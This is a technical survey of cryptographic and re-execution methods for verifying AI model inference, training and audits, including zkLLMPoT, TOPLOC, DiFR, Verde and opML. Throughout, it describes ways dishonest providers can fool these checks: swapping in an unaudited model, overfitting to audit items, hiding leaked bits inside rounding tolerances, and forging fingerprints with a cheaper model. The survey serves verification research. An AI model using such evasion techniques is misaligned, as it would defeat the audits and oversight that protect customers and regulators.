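Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 hardware accelerators for provers and found that only three had been tested on neural networks, all of them convolutional. Nine of the 20 mainly speed up operations used in older kinds of proof system. None was designed around lookup arguments, which took 27–39% of the time in VeriLoRA.

The chip design zkSpeed is reported to be 801 times faster than a CPU, but the most important language-model provers already run on GPUs. Speeding up one operation also doesn't speed up the others, which limits the gain for the whole proof. Chimera, a GPU system, made sumcheck about 8 times faster but whole proofs only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. Even if computing zkLLM's witness took no time, the 2,048-token proof in the first table would be only 1.8 times faster.

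The benchmarks suggest that different operations need different improvements. On an A100, encoding data for hash-based commitments used about three-quarters of the memory bandwidth, so faster memory should help. Lookups used at most 5% of the bandwidth and spent much of their time waiting for parallel threads to finish. Simple sumchecks reached the limit on integer instructions.

Tensor cores may offer the largest gain on hardware that providers already own. TensorZKP reports a 36-fold speedup over a prover that uses a GPU's ordinary cores, though not on a language model. Without tensor cores, Sable probably has less room to improve, because its proofs take only 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as Solberg estimated from the GPU's specifications before building the prover.

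Specialised chips are a riskier investment because proof systems have changed so quickly that a chip designed for one method could be obsolete before it ships. Xia and colleagues see more promise in reusing AI hardware and in running models in integer formats that proof systems can handle directly. The tensor cores could then produce much of the witness while serving the reply. If such changes cut the compute needed for proving by a factor of ten, 1% of serving compute would be enough to prove one reply in 720.

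## Committing to weights and auditing a hidden model

Most customers rely on someone else's test of a model, so they need evidence that the model answering them is the one that passed. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical vendor that fine-tunes a model for safety, reports the good results, and then serves the version without the fine-tuning because it performs better. Commitments can prevent this by tying the audit and the proof of each later reply to the same weights.

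### What the commitment has to cover

Software can use the same weights in different ways. For example, an attention layer of width 2,048 can run as 16 heads of width 128 or as 32 heads of width 64 with the same matrices. The developer therefore also has to fix the architecture and the rounding scales and lookup tables of the integer version. Liang and colleagues make all of these public in zkLLMPoT.

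Other parts of the system also affect the reply. The tokenizer turns text into the numbers the network reads, so the same weights would process a different input if the tokenizer changed. South and colleagues assume that the tokenizer is public. The system prompt, a hidden instruction that the provider puts before the customer's text, can change a model's behaviour drastically, and the sampling rule affects which token the customer gets. Some fine-tuning methods also produce small add-ons called adapters. If a proof covers the base weights but lets the provider pick any adapter, the provider can in effect serve a new model with every reply.

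The developer can put a commitment to each part of the system in a small Merkle tree, whose root then commits to the whole system. If only the system prompt changes, a Merkle opening shows that the weights are still the audited ones. The auditor may still want to repeat any tests that the new prompt could affect.

Changing a single weight produces a new commitment, and the old audit doesn't cover the new model. Providers also tend to run several versions at once, for example while moving customers to a new one. The auditor could publish a list of signed commitments, each with its test results and an expiry date, and remove any version that turns out to have a serious flaw. Customers would check that the commitment in their proof is on the list. Everyone has to see the same list, or a provider could show different commitments to different customers.

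### Why a file hash isn't enough

An auditor who holds the weights needs only an ordinary hash. She runs SHA-256 on the file and compares the result with the published value.

A customer without the weights needs a proof that the reply came from weights matching the published value. If that value is a file hash, the provider must also prove the hash computation. SHA-256 splits a file into 64-byte blocks and puts each one through 64 rounds of operations on individual bits, which are slow to prove in a finite field. A model with 13 billion one-byte weights has about 200 million blocks, so hashing it takes about 13 billion rounds. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) does hash the weights inside its proofs, but its networks have only a few million weights.

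Large systems use polynomial commitments instead, because these directly provide the values that a sumcheck proof needs. zkLLMPoT took 138 to 206 seconds to commit to models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. The developer does this once and reuses the commitment in later audits.

As with a Merkle tree, the developer has to add randomness to hide the weights from someone who can guess them. Liang and colleagues point out that a row of quantized weights can take relatively few values, so they add a fresh random number to the commitment for each row.

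An auditor who has the weights can link the two kinds of commitment. If the developer also gives her the random numbers used to make the polynomial commitment, she can recompute it and confirm that it matches the file she tested. She should test the integer version of the model that the proofs use, because it doesn't always give the same answers as the original.

### Proving a benchmark score

South and colleagues prove that the model produced each of its answers to a public benchmark. Each proof contains a hash of the weights, so anyone can count the correct answers and confirm that the same model gave them all. A customer can later ask for a proof of her own reply and compare its hash with the one in the benchmark proofs.

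Their system was very slow for language models. A proof took 0.3 seconds for a small digit classifier with 3,600 weights, but 2,781 seconds for one token from a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 weights. At that rate, proving 1,000 answers to a multiple-choice test, with one token per answer, would take 32 days. FlashProve's single-token proofs could now cover the same number of answers from a far larger model in about 2.6 hours on one GPU, as long as the questions are short.

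If the developer publishes every answer, competitors could use the answers to train a copy of the model. But outsiders can also use them to look for problems that the overall score hides, such as a face-recognition system that works much better for white men than for other people. The developer can keep the answers private by making a further proof that reveals only the score, but then outsiders can't look for these problems.

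To avoid delays in deployment, South and colleagues suggest sending replies immediately and later proving all of them or only those that customers challenge. A late proof shows that the committed model can produce the reply, not that it did so at the time. This matters most for short answers. If a cheaper model agrees with the audited one on 95% of yes-or-no decisions, a provider that secretly uses it will pass 95% of random challenges.

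### Auditing hidden data as well

ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, extends the idea to training data. The developer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An outsider can then propose any function of the data and weights, and the developer publishes the result with a proof. The examples use small image classifiers and a film recommender.

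| Audit | Scope | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recommender push an item down? (to within 5 percentage points) | 600 samples | $0.42 |
| Same question (to within 1 point) | 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Copyright or demographic disparity | 1,020 flower images | $108 |
| Effect of changing the inputs or training settings | Two training runs | $8,456 |

The first two audits estimate an item's rank from a random sample. The error margins are conservative, since the actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 points. The last audit takes a lot of computation because the developer has to prove two complete training runs.

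The copyright audit checks that no training image closely resembles the copyright holder's work, so it is only as good as its measure of resemblance. Proofs that a developer did not use certain data raise further problems. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against a developer who manipulates the data before committing to it.

### A true proof of a misleading score

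Even a sound proof of a high score can mislead if the developer knew the test items in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* demonstrates this with an insurer that wants to deny as many claims as possible but must pass an accuracy audit.

The insurer trains a decision tree, which classifies each claim through a series of simple questions. Its training data contains every audit item with the correct answer. For each item, the insurer adds copies that each differ slightly in one feature, and labels them all "deny". The tree gets every audit item right and denies nearly every other claim. In experiments with a variant of this attack, models scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source.

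Proving that the training was correct wouldn't help, because the insurer did train the tree on the data it committed to. Statistical comparisons between the training and audit data may not help either, because the insurer can add more copies of the audit items until the averages match. The main experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are only preliminary, but training a language model on benchmark questions can inflate its score in much the same way.

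*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* examined nine earlier protocols and judged six of them at least partly vulnerable. Several of the papers either suggest using public datasets or don't specify when the developer sees the test data. The scheme by South and colleagues was not among the nine but has the same weakness, and they acknowledge that a developer could overfit to the benchmark.

### Commit, then challenge

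The remedy is to reveal the test items only after the developer has committed to the model. The developer then cannot fit the model to those items, and the proof would fail if the developer used any other model.

Suppose that the auditor draws 1,000 insurance claims at random after the commitment, and the proof shows that the model decided 920 of them correctly. The 92% score is then practically certain for these 1,000 claims. The accuracy on future claims is still an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about

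0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) = 0.92 ± 0.017,

or 90.3% to 93.7%. The auditor can reasonably certify an accuracy of at least 90%, but not of at least 92%. If the developer had known 300 of the claims in advance and made sure the model got them right, the same score would mean only 620 correct decisions out of the other 700, or 88.6%.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* proves a more cautious guarantee. A model whose true error rate is more than four percentage points above the agreed limit has less than a 0.1% chance of passing a test on 10,000 fresh items. Reducing the margin to two points takes 40,000 items.

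The auditor also has to count failed attempts. A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores at least 920 out of 1,000 about 2% of the time. If a developer committed to 50 such models and had each one tested on fresh claims, there would be a 64% chance that at least one reached 920. Each attempt needs fresh claims because the developer has seen the old ones, and drawing and labelling them could easily become a large part of the cost of auditing.

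### zkLLMPoT

Liang and colleagues published a commit-then-challenge protocol for language models in October 2026. Despite its name, which stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training", it proves nothing about how the developer trained the model. It proves how well the finished model does on the auditor's texts:

1. The auditor chooses a measure and an acceptable range for the result. The developer turns the architecture and the measure into a fixed set of equations.
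2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model, commits to the intermediate values, and proves the result with sumchecks and lookups.
5. The auditor checks the proof, using her own copy of the texts and lookup tables, and accepts if the result is in range.

The usual measure is the model's average error in predicting the next token. To test for bias, the auditor can compare this error on texts about two groups. An unusually low error on a text suggests the model has memorised it. To test safety, she can measure how readily the model predicts a suitable refusal to a harmful request.

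The proving time for one text of 512 tokens is 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, up from the 41 to 59 seconds given earlier for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These times are sums over the main operations, not timings of a complete proof. Liang and colleagues also estimated some of the times for the 13-billion-weight model from smaller tests. A real audit would probably take longer. At 131 seconds per text, 1,000 texts would take 36 GPU-hours, which is practical for an occasional audit.

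*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) calls proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights and proposes running evaluations in attested hardware instead. FlashProve's speed suggests that proofs are no longer prohibitive for a one-off test. Attested hardware may still be better for checking a constant stream of replies, if the auditor trusts the chip maker. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full zero-knowledge audits for checks on demand, and sampling or trusted hardware for large volumes.

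### Proving that a model is fair

Demographic parity is one of the simplest measures of group fairness. It compares how often a model gives two groups a favourable decision:

gap = |P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)|

A model passes if the gap is no larger than an agreed threshold. If a lender's model approves 300 of 500 women and 340 of 500 men, the gap is 8 percentage points, so the model would pass with a threshold of 10 and fail with a threshold of 5. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap among future applicants runs from about 2 to 14 points. The gap also doesn't measure whether the model approved the right people.

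*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) avoids test data by giving each applicant her own certificate. The certificate specifies a distance and guarantees that anyone whose other features differ from hers by no more than that distance would get the same decision, whatever their sex or other protected characteristic.

FairProof finds the certificate by using the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of possible applicants into regions and applies a linear formula in each one. The algorithm starts in the applicant's region and crosses into neighbouring regions, nearest boundary first, until it reaches a boundary where the decision changes. It repeats the search for every value of the protected characteristic and keeps the shortest distance. The proof uses a slightly simpler distance calculation that can understate the certificate but never overstate it.

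On a German credit dataset, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average to produce and was 43.5 KB. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of at most eight neurons each. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the method is unlikely to work for large models. A certificate also doesn't detect indirect discrimination, for example by a model that ignores race but relies on postcodes.

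*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) tests demographic parity on the provider's real customers. The provider first commits to a model and proves that its parity gap is small on data the provider chose. During deployment, each customer gets her answer immediately and sends the auditor a hash of her query and the answer. Later, the provider proves that the gap is also small across all the recorded queries. It also proves, for a random sample of them, that the committed model gave the recorded answer and that the record matches the customer's hash. A provider that chose flattering data at the start would fail this later stage.

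This adds 0.23 seconds to each customer's request. The number of answers to check stays roughly constant as the number of customers grows, so the later audit averages 0.0058 seconds per query for a network with 130 weights and 9.7 seconds for one with 42.5 million. By comparison, Franzese and colleagues say FairProof takes nearly four minutes per query for the 130-weight network.

Spot checks can miss a small number of false records, which matters more when one group is small. If a group makes up a tenth of applicants, falsifying 1% of all records could change the group's approval rate by 10 percentage points. The sample has to be large enough to catch falsification on that scale.

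OATH also assumes that the provider can't invent customers. Suppose a lender approves 400 of 1,000 women and 600 of 1,000 men. It could raise the women's approval rate to 60%, the same as the men's, by adding 500 fictitious women and approving them all. Cryptography alone can't prevent this, so someone has to verify that the applicants are real.

*FairZK* (2025) calculates an upper limit on a model's unfairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs, so it needs no test items or customer records. Proving the result for a model with 47 million weights took 343 seconds. Because the limit can be higher than the model's actual unfairness, a fair model might fail. The auditor also has to make sure that the summary information describes the people the model will be used to assess.

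## Why honest runs give different numbers

An auditor who has the weights can check a reply without a cryptographic proof by running the model again on the same prompt. But two honest runs often give slightly different numbers, and sometimes different text, even when the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

### The order of additions

As the example with 16,777,216 showed, floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. In extreme cases, rounding can remove the whole answer. Take a = 0.1, b = 10^20 and c = −10^20:

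```
(a + b) + c  =  10^20 - 10^20  =  0
a + (b + c)  =  0.1 + 0        =  0.1
```

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the chip adds it to 10^20. The example comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), which also lists eight numbers that gave 102 different sums when added in different orders.

Each entry of a matrix product in a language model is a sum of thousands of terms. The GPU program that computes it, called a kernel, often divides the sum among many small processors. In some kernels, each processor adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition varies from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model's forward pass normally contains no such additions, although they are the usual explanation for varying replies. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*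 (Cankaya, 2026) found them only in certain kernels for integer-quantized weights. They are more of a problem in training, where some kernels use them to compute gradients.

In inference, the main cause is batch size, the number of customer requests a server handles together. With a large batch, each processor can compute whole sums by itself, but with a small one the kernel may split each sum to keep all the processors busy. The last digits of the computed numbers therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times without random sampling and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

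Software versions can also change the results, because they affect which kernel runs. Cankaya found that moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, changed the values inside one model by 1–5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. Tensor cores in different types of chip also add and round differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation whose result is 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. In Cankaya's tests, two cards of the same type gave the same results.

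### How a rounding error changes the text

A small error changes the next token only if the two best tokens have nearly equal scores. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between the top two scores was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions, so the top token there was at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. Switching to another type of GPU changed the gap by a median of 0.063 at ordinary 16-bit precision.

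These figures imply that roughly 0.3% of tokens flip, so a 300-token reply has about a 60% chance of containing at least one flip. After the first flip, every later forward pass runs on different text, so the two replies can end up differing widely. In tests on math and science problems, 31% to 100% of the problems got a different reply on at least one of three GPU types.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a near-tie can also occur when the model chooses which expert will process a token. A difference in the last digit can then send the token to an expert with different weights, which can make the difference much larger. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about AI verification, lists this among the obstacles to checking by re-running. Karvonen and colleagues add that the choice of expert can depend on the other requests in the batch, because some models limit how many tokens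 each expert can take.

Higher precision makes flips rarer but does not eliminate them. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, at most 0.51% of problems got different replies with 32-bit arithmetic. They found that the number of flips falls in proportion to the size of the errors, so there is no threshold below which flips stop.

### Hiding inside a tolerance

A checker who re-runs the computation must either reproduce every bit or accept small differences, which a dishonest provider can exploit. If the checker would accept either of two tokens at 2% of positions, a 1,000-token reply has 20 such positions, and the provider can hide one bit at each. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key this way would take 13 replies, while leaking a 200 GB model would take 80 billion.

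According to Cankaya, a data centre could also add unreported requests to a batch, and the reported replies would change only in their last digits. This matters for agreements that limit computing. Tolerances also turned out to be a weak point of proof-of-learning, a method for checking training.

### Making inference repeatable

The simplest remedy may be to record the conditions of each run. Cankaya got identical bits from unmodified serving software by fixing the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how the model was split across GPUs, and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes much from moment to moment, and recording it takes one integer per forward pass.

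The checker can use a different chip from the provider's. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B at 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program is slow, but the checker can work on a sample. If a provider misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. By Cankaya's estimates, checking that many requests to a large model would keep at least 30 server processors busy for a day. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or training.

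Another approach is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, such a kernel always uses three blocks of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of blocks to suit the load. When Thinking Machines Lab used these kernels, all 1,000 replies to its prompt about Feynman were identical. But matrix products ran about 20% slower, and a test workload on Qwen3-8B took 55 seconds instead of 26. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds.

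These kernels were a demonstration, and Thinking Machines Lab had not put much effort into optimizing them. Cankaya cites a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that its own batch-invariant kernels add close to zero overhead when generating text. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang has also adopted the idea. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating tokens with ordinary fast kernels and then replaying them in batches of a fixed shape. The server releases tokens only after the replay confirms them, and rolls back if it finds a mismatch.

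Batch invariance stops the batch size from affecting the numbers, so arms-control-style monitors can't use them to detect unreported requests. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on the batch size. That would help only partly, because in his tests the batch size stopped affecting the processing of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

### Identical results on different chips

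Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different chips. RepOps, a software library from the decentralized-computing company Gensyn, makes all chips perform operations in the same order. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which uses RepOps for a training run that outsiders can audit, reports bit-identical results on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs.

RepOps also has to remove differences other than addition order. For example, Apple GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA GPUs normally keep them. RepOps matches the more limited chip by replacing these numbers with zero everywhere. The version in *Verde* (2025), a system for settling disputes over re-run computations, supports only 32-bit numbers, because chips follow the floating-point standard most consistently at that precision.

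Cooper and colleagues also fix the order and use 32-bit arithmetic, but only for the layers that multiply by weight matrices. These layers gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100. Across twelve combinations of model and test, only one problem still got different replies, because of an attention kernel that the method doesn't cover. The method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier 32-bit method, but it can't use tensor cores, which provide most of an H100's speed.

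### Recording rounding decisions

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes letting the chips add in different orders and removing most of the resulting differences by rounding. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit precision and rounds the result to 32 bits, which discards the extra digits where most of the differences occur.

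This fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two permitted numbers. For example, if the trainer's chip gives 2.4999 and the auditor's gives 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers produces 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records "down" in a log, and the auditor rounds down as well.

The trainer records a rounding direction only for values far enough from a permitted number, and otherwise writes "ignore". For example, if the trainer has 2.0001 and the auditor has 1.9999, both round to 2 without help, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 1.

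With this method, three types of GPU produced exactly the same weights when training the image classifier ResNet-50 and when fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Storage is the larger obstacle. The compressed log for GPT-2 takes about 20 MB per step, and each step covers only 512 tokens. At that rate, training even this small model on a trillion tokens would produce about 40 petabytes of logs. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, so nearly all of the log is unnecessary, but nobody can reliably predict which entries will matter.

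A dishonest trainer who knows the auditor's chip could also choose which way to round in close cases. With n such cases, the trainer could pick from up to 2^n slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues think this is unlikely to allow a particular backdoor to be planted, because the trainer must still use the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work.

### The price of repeatable training

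Making training repeatable on the same hardware adds much less overhead. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports an overhead of 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s, mostly from computing the gradients of attention. At the same percentages, a $100 million training run would cost an extra $1.6–8.2 million.

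That extrapolation assumes the overhead stays the same for much larger models. It also excludes tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix products across several GPUs and requires them to add up their partial results. With existing software, making those additions repeatable reduces communication bandwidth by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a custom kernel to avoid this loss.

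### Comparing fingerprints with TOPLOC

The alternative to exact repetition is to measure how much honest runs differ and look for larger differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with the activations, the numbers a layer produces, from the last layer before the token scores. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations and their positions, because rounding errors affect large values least. The provider encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes.

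The verifier then runs the model over the finished text in one pass and compares the activations. It rejects the reply if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much. Across different GPUs and attention kernels, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches, and swapping the model caused at least 125. TOPLOC gave no false alarms and caught all the cheating in these tests, which also included passing off 16-bit arithmetic as 32-bit.

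Checking is much faster than generating because the verifier can process all the tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model with the help of untrusted computers, used TOPLOC to check their work and reports that checking was up to 100 times as fast as generation.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect too. A provider can also have a cheaper model write the reply, then run the advertised model over that reply once to get valid fingerprints.

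### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, can also check the choice of tokens. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. Suppose "cat" scores 2.0 and "dog" scores 1.5, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the next token is "dog". A verifier with the same seed gets the same random numbers and should also get "dog". If the provider's reply has "cat", the verifier records the gap between the two totals, 0.3.

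Honest runs agree on more than 98% of tokens, and when they disagree, the gaps are usually small. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with those from known honest runs. A second version of DiFR compresses activations with a random projection and compares those instead.

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. A value of 1.00 means the method separates honest from altered runs perfectly with at most 1% false alarms, and 0.50 is no better than guessing.

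| Change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Activations, 4 tokens | Activations, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit storage of keys and values | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Slightly more random sampling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Activations reveal quantization after far fewer tokens, but almost nothing about sampling. The token method missed the slight change in sampling here because the honest runs came from different GPUs and so varied more. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

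Without a shared seed, the verifier can still test whether the tokens are plausible on average, but this test is easier to fool. Karvonen and colleagues defeated one by adjusting the randomness of a quantized model's sampling until its average matched the original's.

In November 2025, they also used DiFR to test five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but at least two of the three used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high DiFR score is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a provider is cheating.

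That audit needed no seed because it used requests without random sampling. A dishonest provider could serve such requests properly and cheat on the rest, so a verifier also needs to check ordinary traffic, which requires the seed and the exact sampling procedure. The verifier also needs the weights and everything the model processed, including any hidden system prompt or reasoning. A closed provider's customers normally have none of these, but the provider can use TOPLOC or DiFR to find its own faults.

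## Checking by re-running, and its use in decentralized networks

When two parties run the same computation and get different results, at least one of them is wrong. A customer could check the results by running the computation herself, but if she had enough hardware for that, she probably wouldn't have hired anyone. Refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2013, lets her settle the dispute by repeating only a tiny part of the work. Honest parties must get results that are identical bit for bit, so the method depends on reproducible operators, rounding logs or integer arithmetic.

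### Finding the first disagreement

Suppose a customer hires companies A and B to train the same model for 1,024 steps, with the same starting weights and data. Each company hashes the model's state after every step, and their final hashes differ.

The referee, who may be the customer, asks both for their hash at the midpoint, step 512. If the hashes match, the referee searches the second half, and otherwise the first. Each round halves the range, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one. If B cheated in step 700, the search goes like this:

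| Round | Step compared | Hashes | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Same | 512–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Different | 512–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Same | 640–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Different | 640–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Same | 672–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Same | 688–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Same | 696–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Different | 696–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Same | 698–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Same | 699–700 |

The companies agree on the state after step 699 but not on the state after step 700. The referee runs step 700 from the agreed state and checks whose hash is right. B gains nothing by lying during the search, because a false hash for step 512 would only send the referee to the first half, where it would find another step that B can't justify.

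One training step of a large model is still too much work for most referees, so the search continues inside the step. A step is a long list of operators, such as matrix products and additions. If step 700 has 4,096 operators, another twelve rounds find the first one on which the companies differ. Alternatively, each company can send all 4,096 hashes at once, which takes 128 KB. The referee then runs only the operator where they first differ.

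The search inside a step is more complicated because an operator can read the outputs of several earlier operators. The companies might agree on the output of operator 2,000 but not on that of operator 1,500, which operator 2,001 also reads. Jois and colleagues use the same kind of search for a single inference. They attach to each value a hash of all the values before it, so two entries match only if everything before them matches too.

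### Verde and optimistic verifiable training

Hashing the full state after every step is slow. *Verde* reports about 15 seconds per hash on a CPU for an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Trainers using Verde therefore save only some checkpoints and recompute others if there is a dispute. In the example, they could save one every 32 steps. In a dispute, each company sends one message with 32 hashes, which identifies the disputed segment. Both companies re-run those 32 steps and send a second message, which identifies the disputed step. They re-run that step once more to hash its operators, so each company repeats 33 steps, or about 3% of the training.

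Each checkpoint hash is the root of a Merkle tree over the operators of the preceding step. This prevents a trainer from describing the step one way in the first search and another way in the second. Once the referee reaches the disputed operator, it consults the customer's specification if the trainers disagree about how the network is wired. If they disagree about an input, a Merkle opening shows which input is correct. The referee runs the operator only if they disagree about its output. Running it takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

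The referee accepts the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them cheat, it accepts a wrong one, and there is no dispute to settle if their wrong results match. Hiring more trainers helps only if they are independent, and two companies that rent from the same data centre may not be.

The main drawback is that at least two parties do all the work, using slower software. On an A100 GPU, RepOps, Verde's library of reproducible operators, added 58% to the inference time of a 1-billion-weight Llama model and 67% to its training time. Two trainers would therefore do about 3.3 times the work of one ordinary run. The overhead was 98% for inference with the 8-billion-weight model, and 374% for training the smaller model on an older T4. These figures are for 32-bit runs on a single GPU. Large models usually train at 16 bits on many GPUs, so the real overhead would probably be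 higher. The figures also exclude the time to settle a dispute.

*Verde* contrasts this with cryptographic proofs that take at least 10,000 times as long as the computation. That figure is out of date for inference, since FlashProve's overhead is about 72-fold.

In the protocol by Srivastava and colleagues, only one company trains the model at first. A suspicious customer asks an auditor to repeat the training, using the trainer's log of rounding decisions. The trainer and the auditor put the hashes of their checkpoints into Merkle trees and compare the trees from the root down until they find the first checkpoint that differs. A judge can then examine the evidence and penalise the trainer for cheating or the auditor for a false alarm. A trainer who doesn't reveal a requested hash in time fails the audit.

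This search stops at a checkpoint, so the judge may have to re-run all the training since the previous checkpoint. Srivastava and colleagues assume the judge can re-run about one epoch, a full pass through the training data. For VGG-11, a small image classifier, training and auditing took 6 seconds per step, while a zero-knowledge proof method published in 2024 took 22 minutes per step.

If several auditors repeat the training, only one needs to be honest. But each auditor needs the data, the weights and enough hardware to train the model. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that competing providers could audit each other, which seems plausible for open models but less so for a company that keeps its weights private.

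### The challenge window

A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep in agreement, and a smart contract is a program that all of them run. A contract can be trusted to judge a dispute, but it computes very slowly. Conway, So and colleagues (2024) estimate in *opML* that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 integer matrices on Ethereum would far exceed the limit on computation in one block.

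In opML, a provider runs the model on ordinary hardware and posts the result on the blockchain with a deposit. Anyone who has also put down a deposit can re-run the model and challenge the result during a fixed window. After a challenge, the two parties first use their normal hardware to search for the disputed operator. They then translate that operator into instructions for a simple simulated processor and search for the disputed instruction. The contract executes that instruction and takes the loser's deposit.

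The search has two stages because the simulated processor can't use a GPU and has at most 4 GB of memory. The 7-billion-weight LLaMA model in Conway and colleagues' tests takes about 26 GB, and in normal operation it ran on a PC with 32 GB.

If nobody checks a false result, it becomes final when the challenge window closes. The window therefore has to be long enough for someone to re-run the model, notice the error and get a challenge onto the blockchain. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) and *Fortytwo* (2025) both give seven days as typical. Customers can read the answer immediately, but a contract that pays out based on it should wait until the window closes. Malicious challengers can also delay a correct result. With ten validators (parties who check results), nine could each start a dispute in turn before the result becomes final. Re-running the model also reduces privacy, because challengers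 need the customer's prompt.

Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten validators has a 50% chance of being dishonest, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. This assumes that the validators are independent and that an honest validator does the checking, which may not be worth the expense.

### Opening a random path

Checking would take much less computation if nobody had to re-run the model. In the spot-check protocol by Jois and colleagues, the verifier follows a random path back through a run's committed values. At each point, the verifier asks for the values and weights that produced the current value and checks the calculation. Isolated checks would be less effective because two related models often differ little in their early layers. A path always includes the late layers and ends at an input that the verifier knows.

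On Llama-2-7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run, and the proof was about 3.4 MB and took 12 milliseconds to check. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof, although its proofs are only 183 kB. But zkLLM dates from 2024. Anthropic's FlashProve, on a faster GPU, would take about 0.6 seconds to prove a run of the same length (64 tokens) at its batch rate of 110 tokens per second. This suggests that the speed advantage over current proofs is closer to a hundredfold than to the 67,000-fold in the original comparison.

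The provider gives a weaker guarantee in exchange for this speed. Jois and colleagues define "other-model soundness", which covers a provider that runs a different model and commits honestly to that model's values. They tested this by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 short texts and found measurable differences on every path. They also tried to forge intermediate values that would fit a false output. In about 3.5 million path checks of one such attack, no forgery came close to passing.

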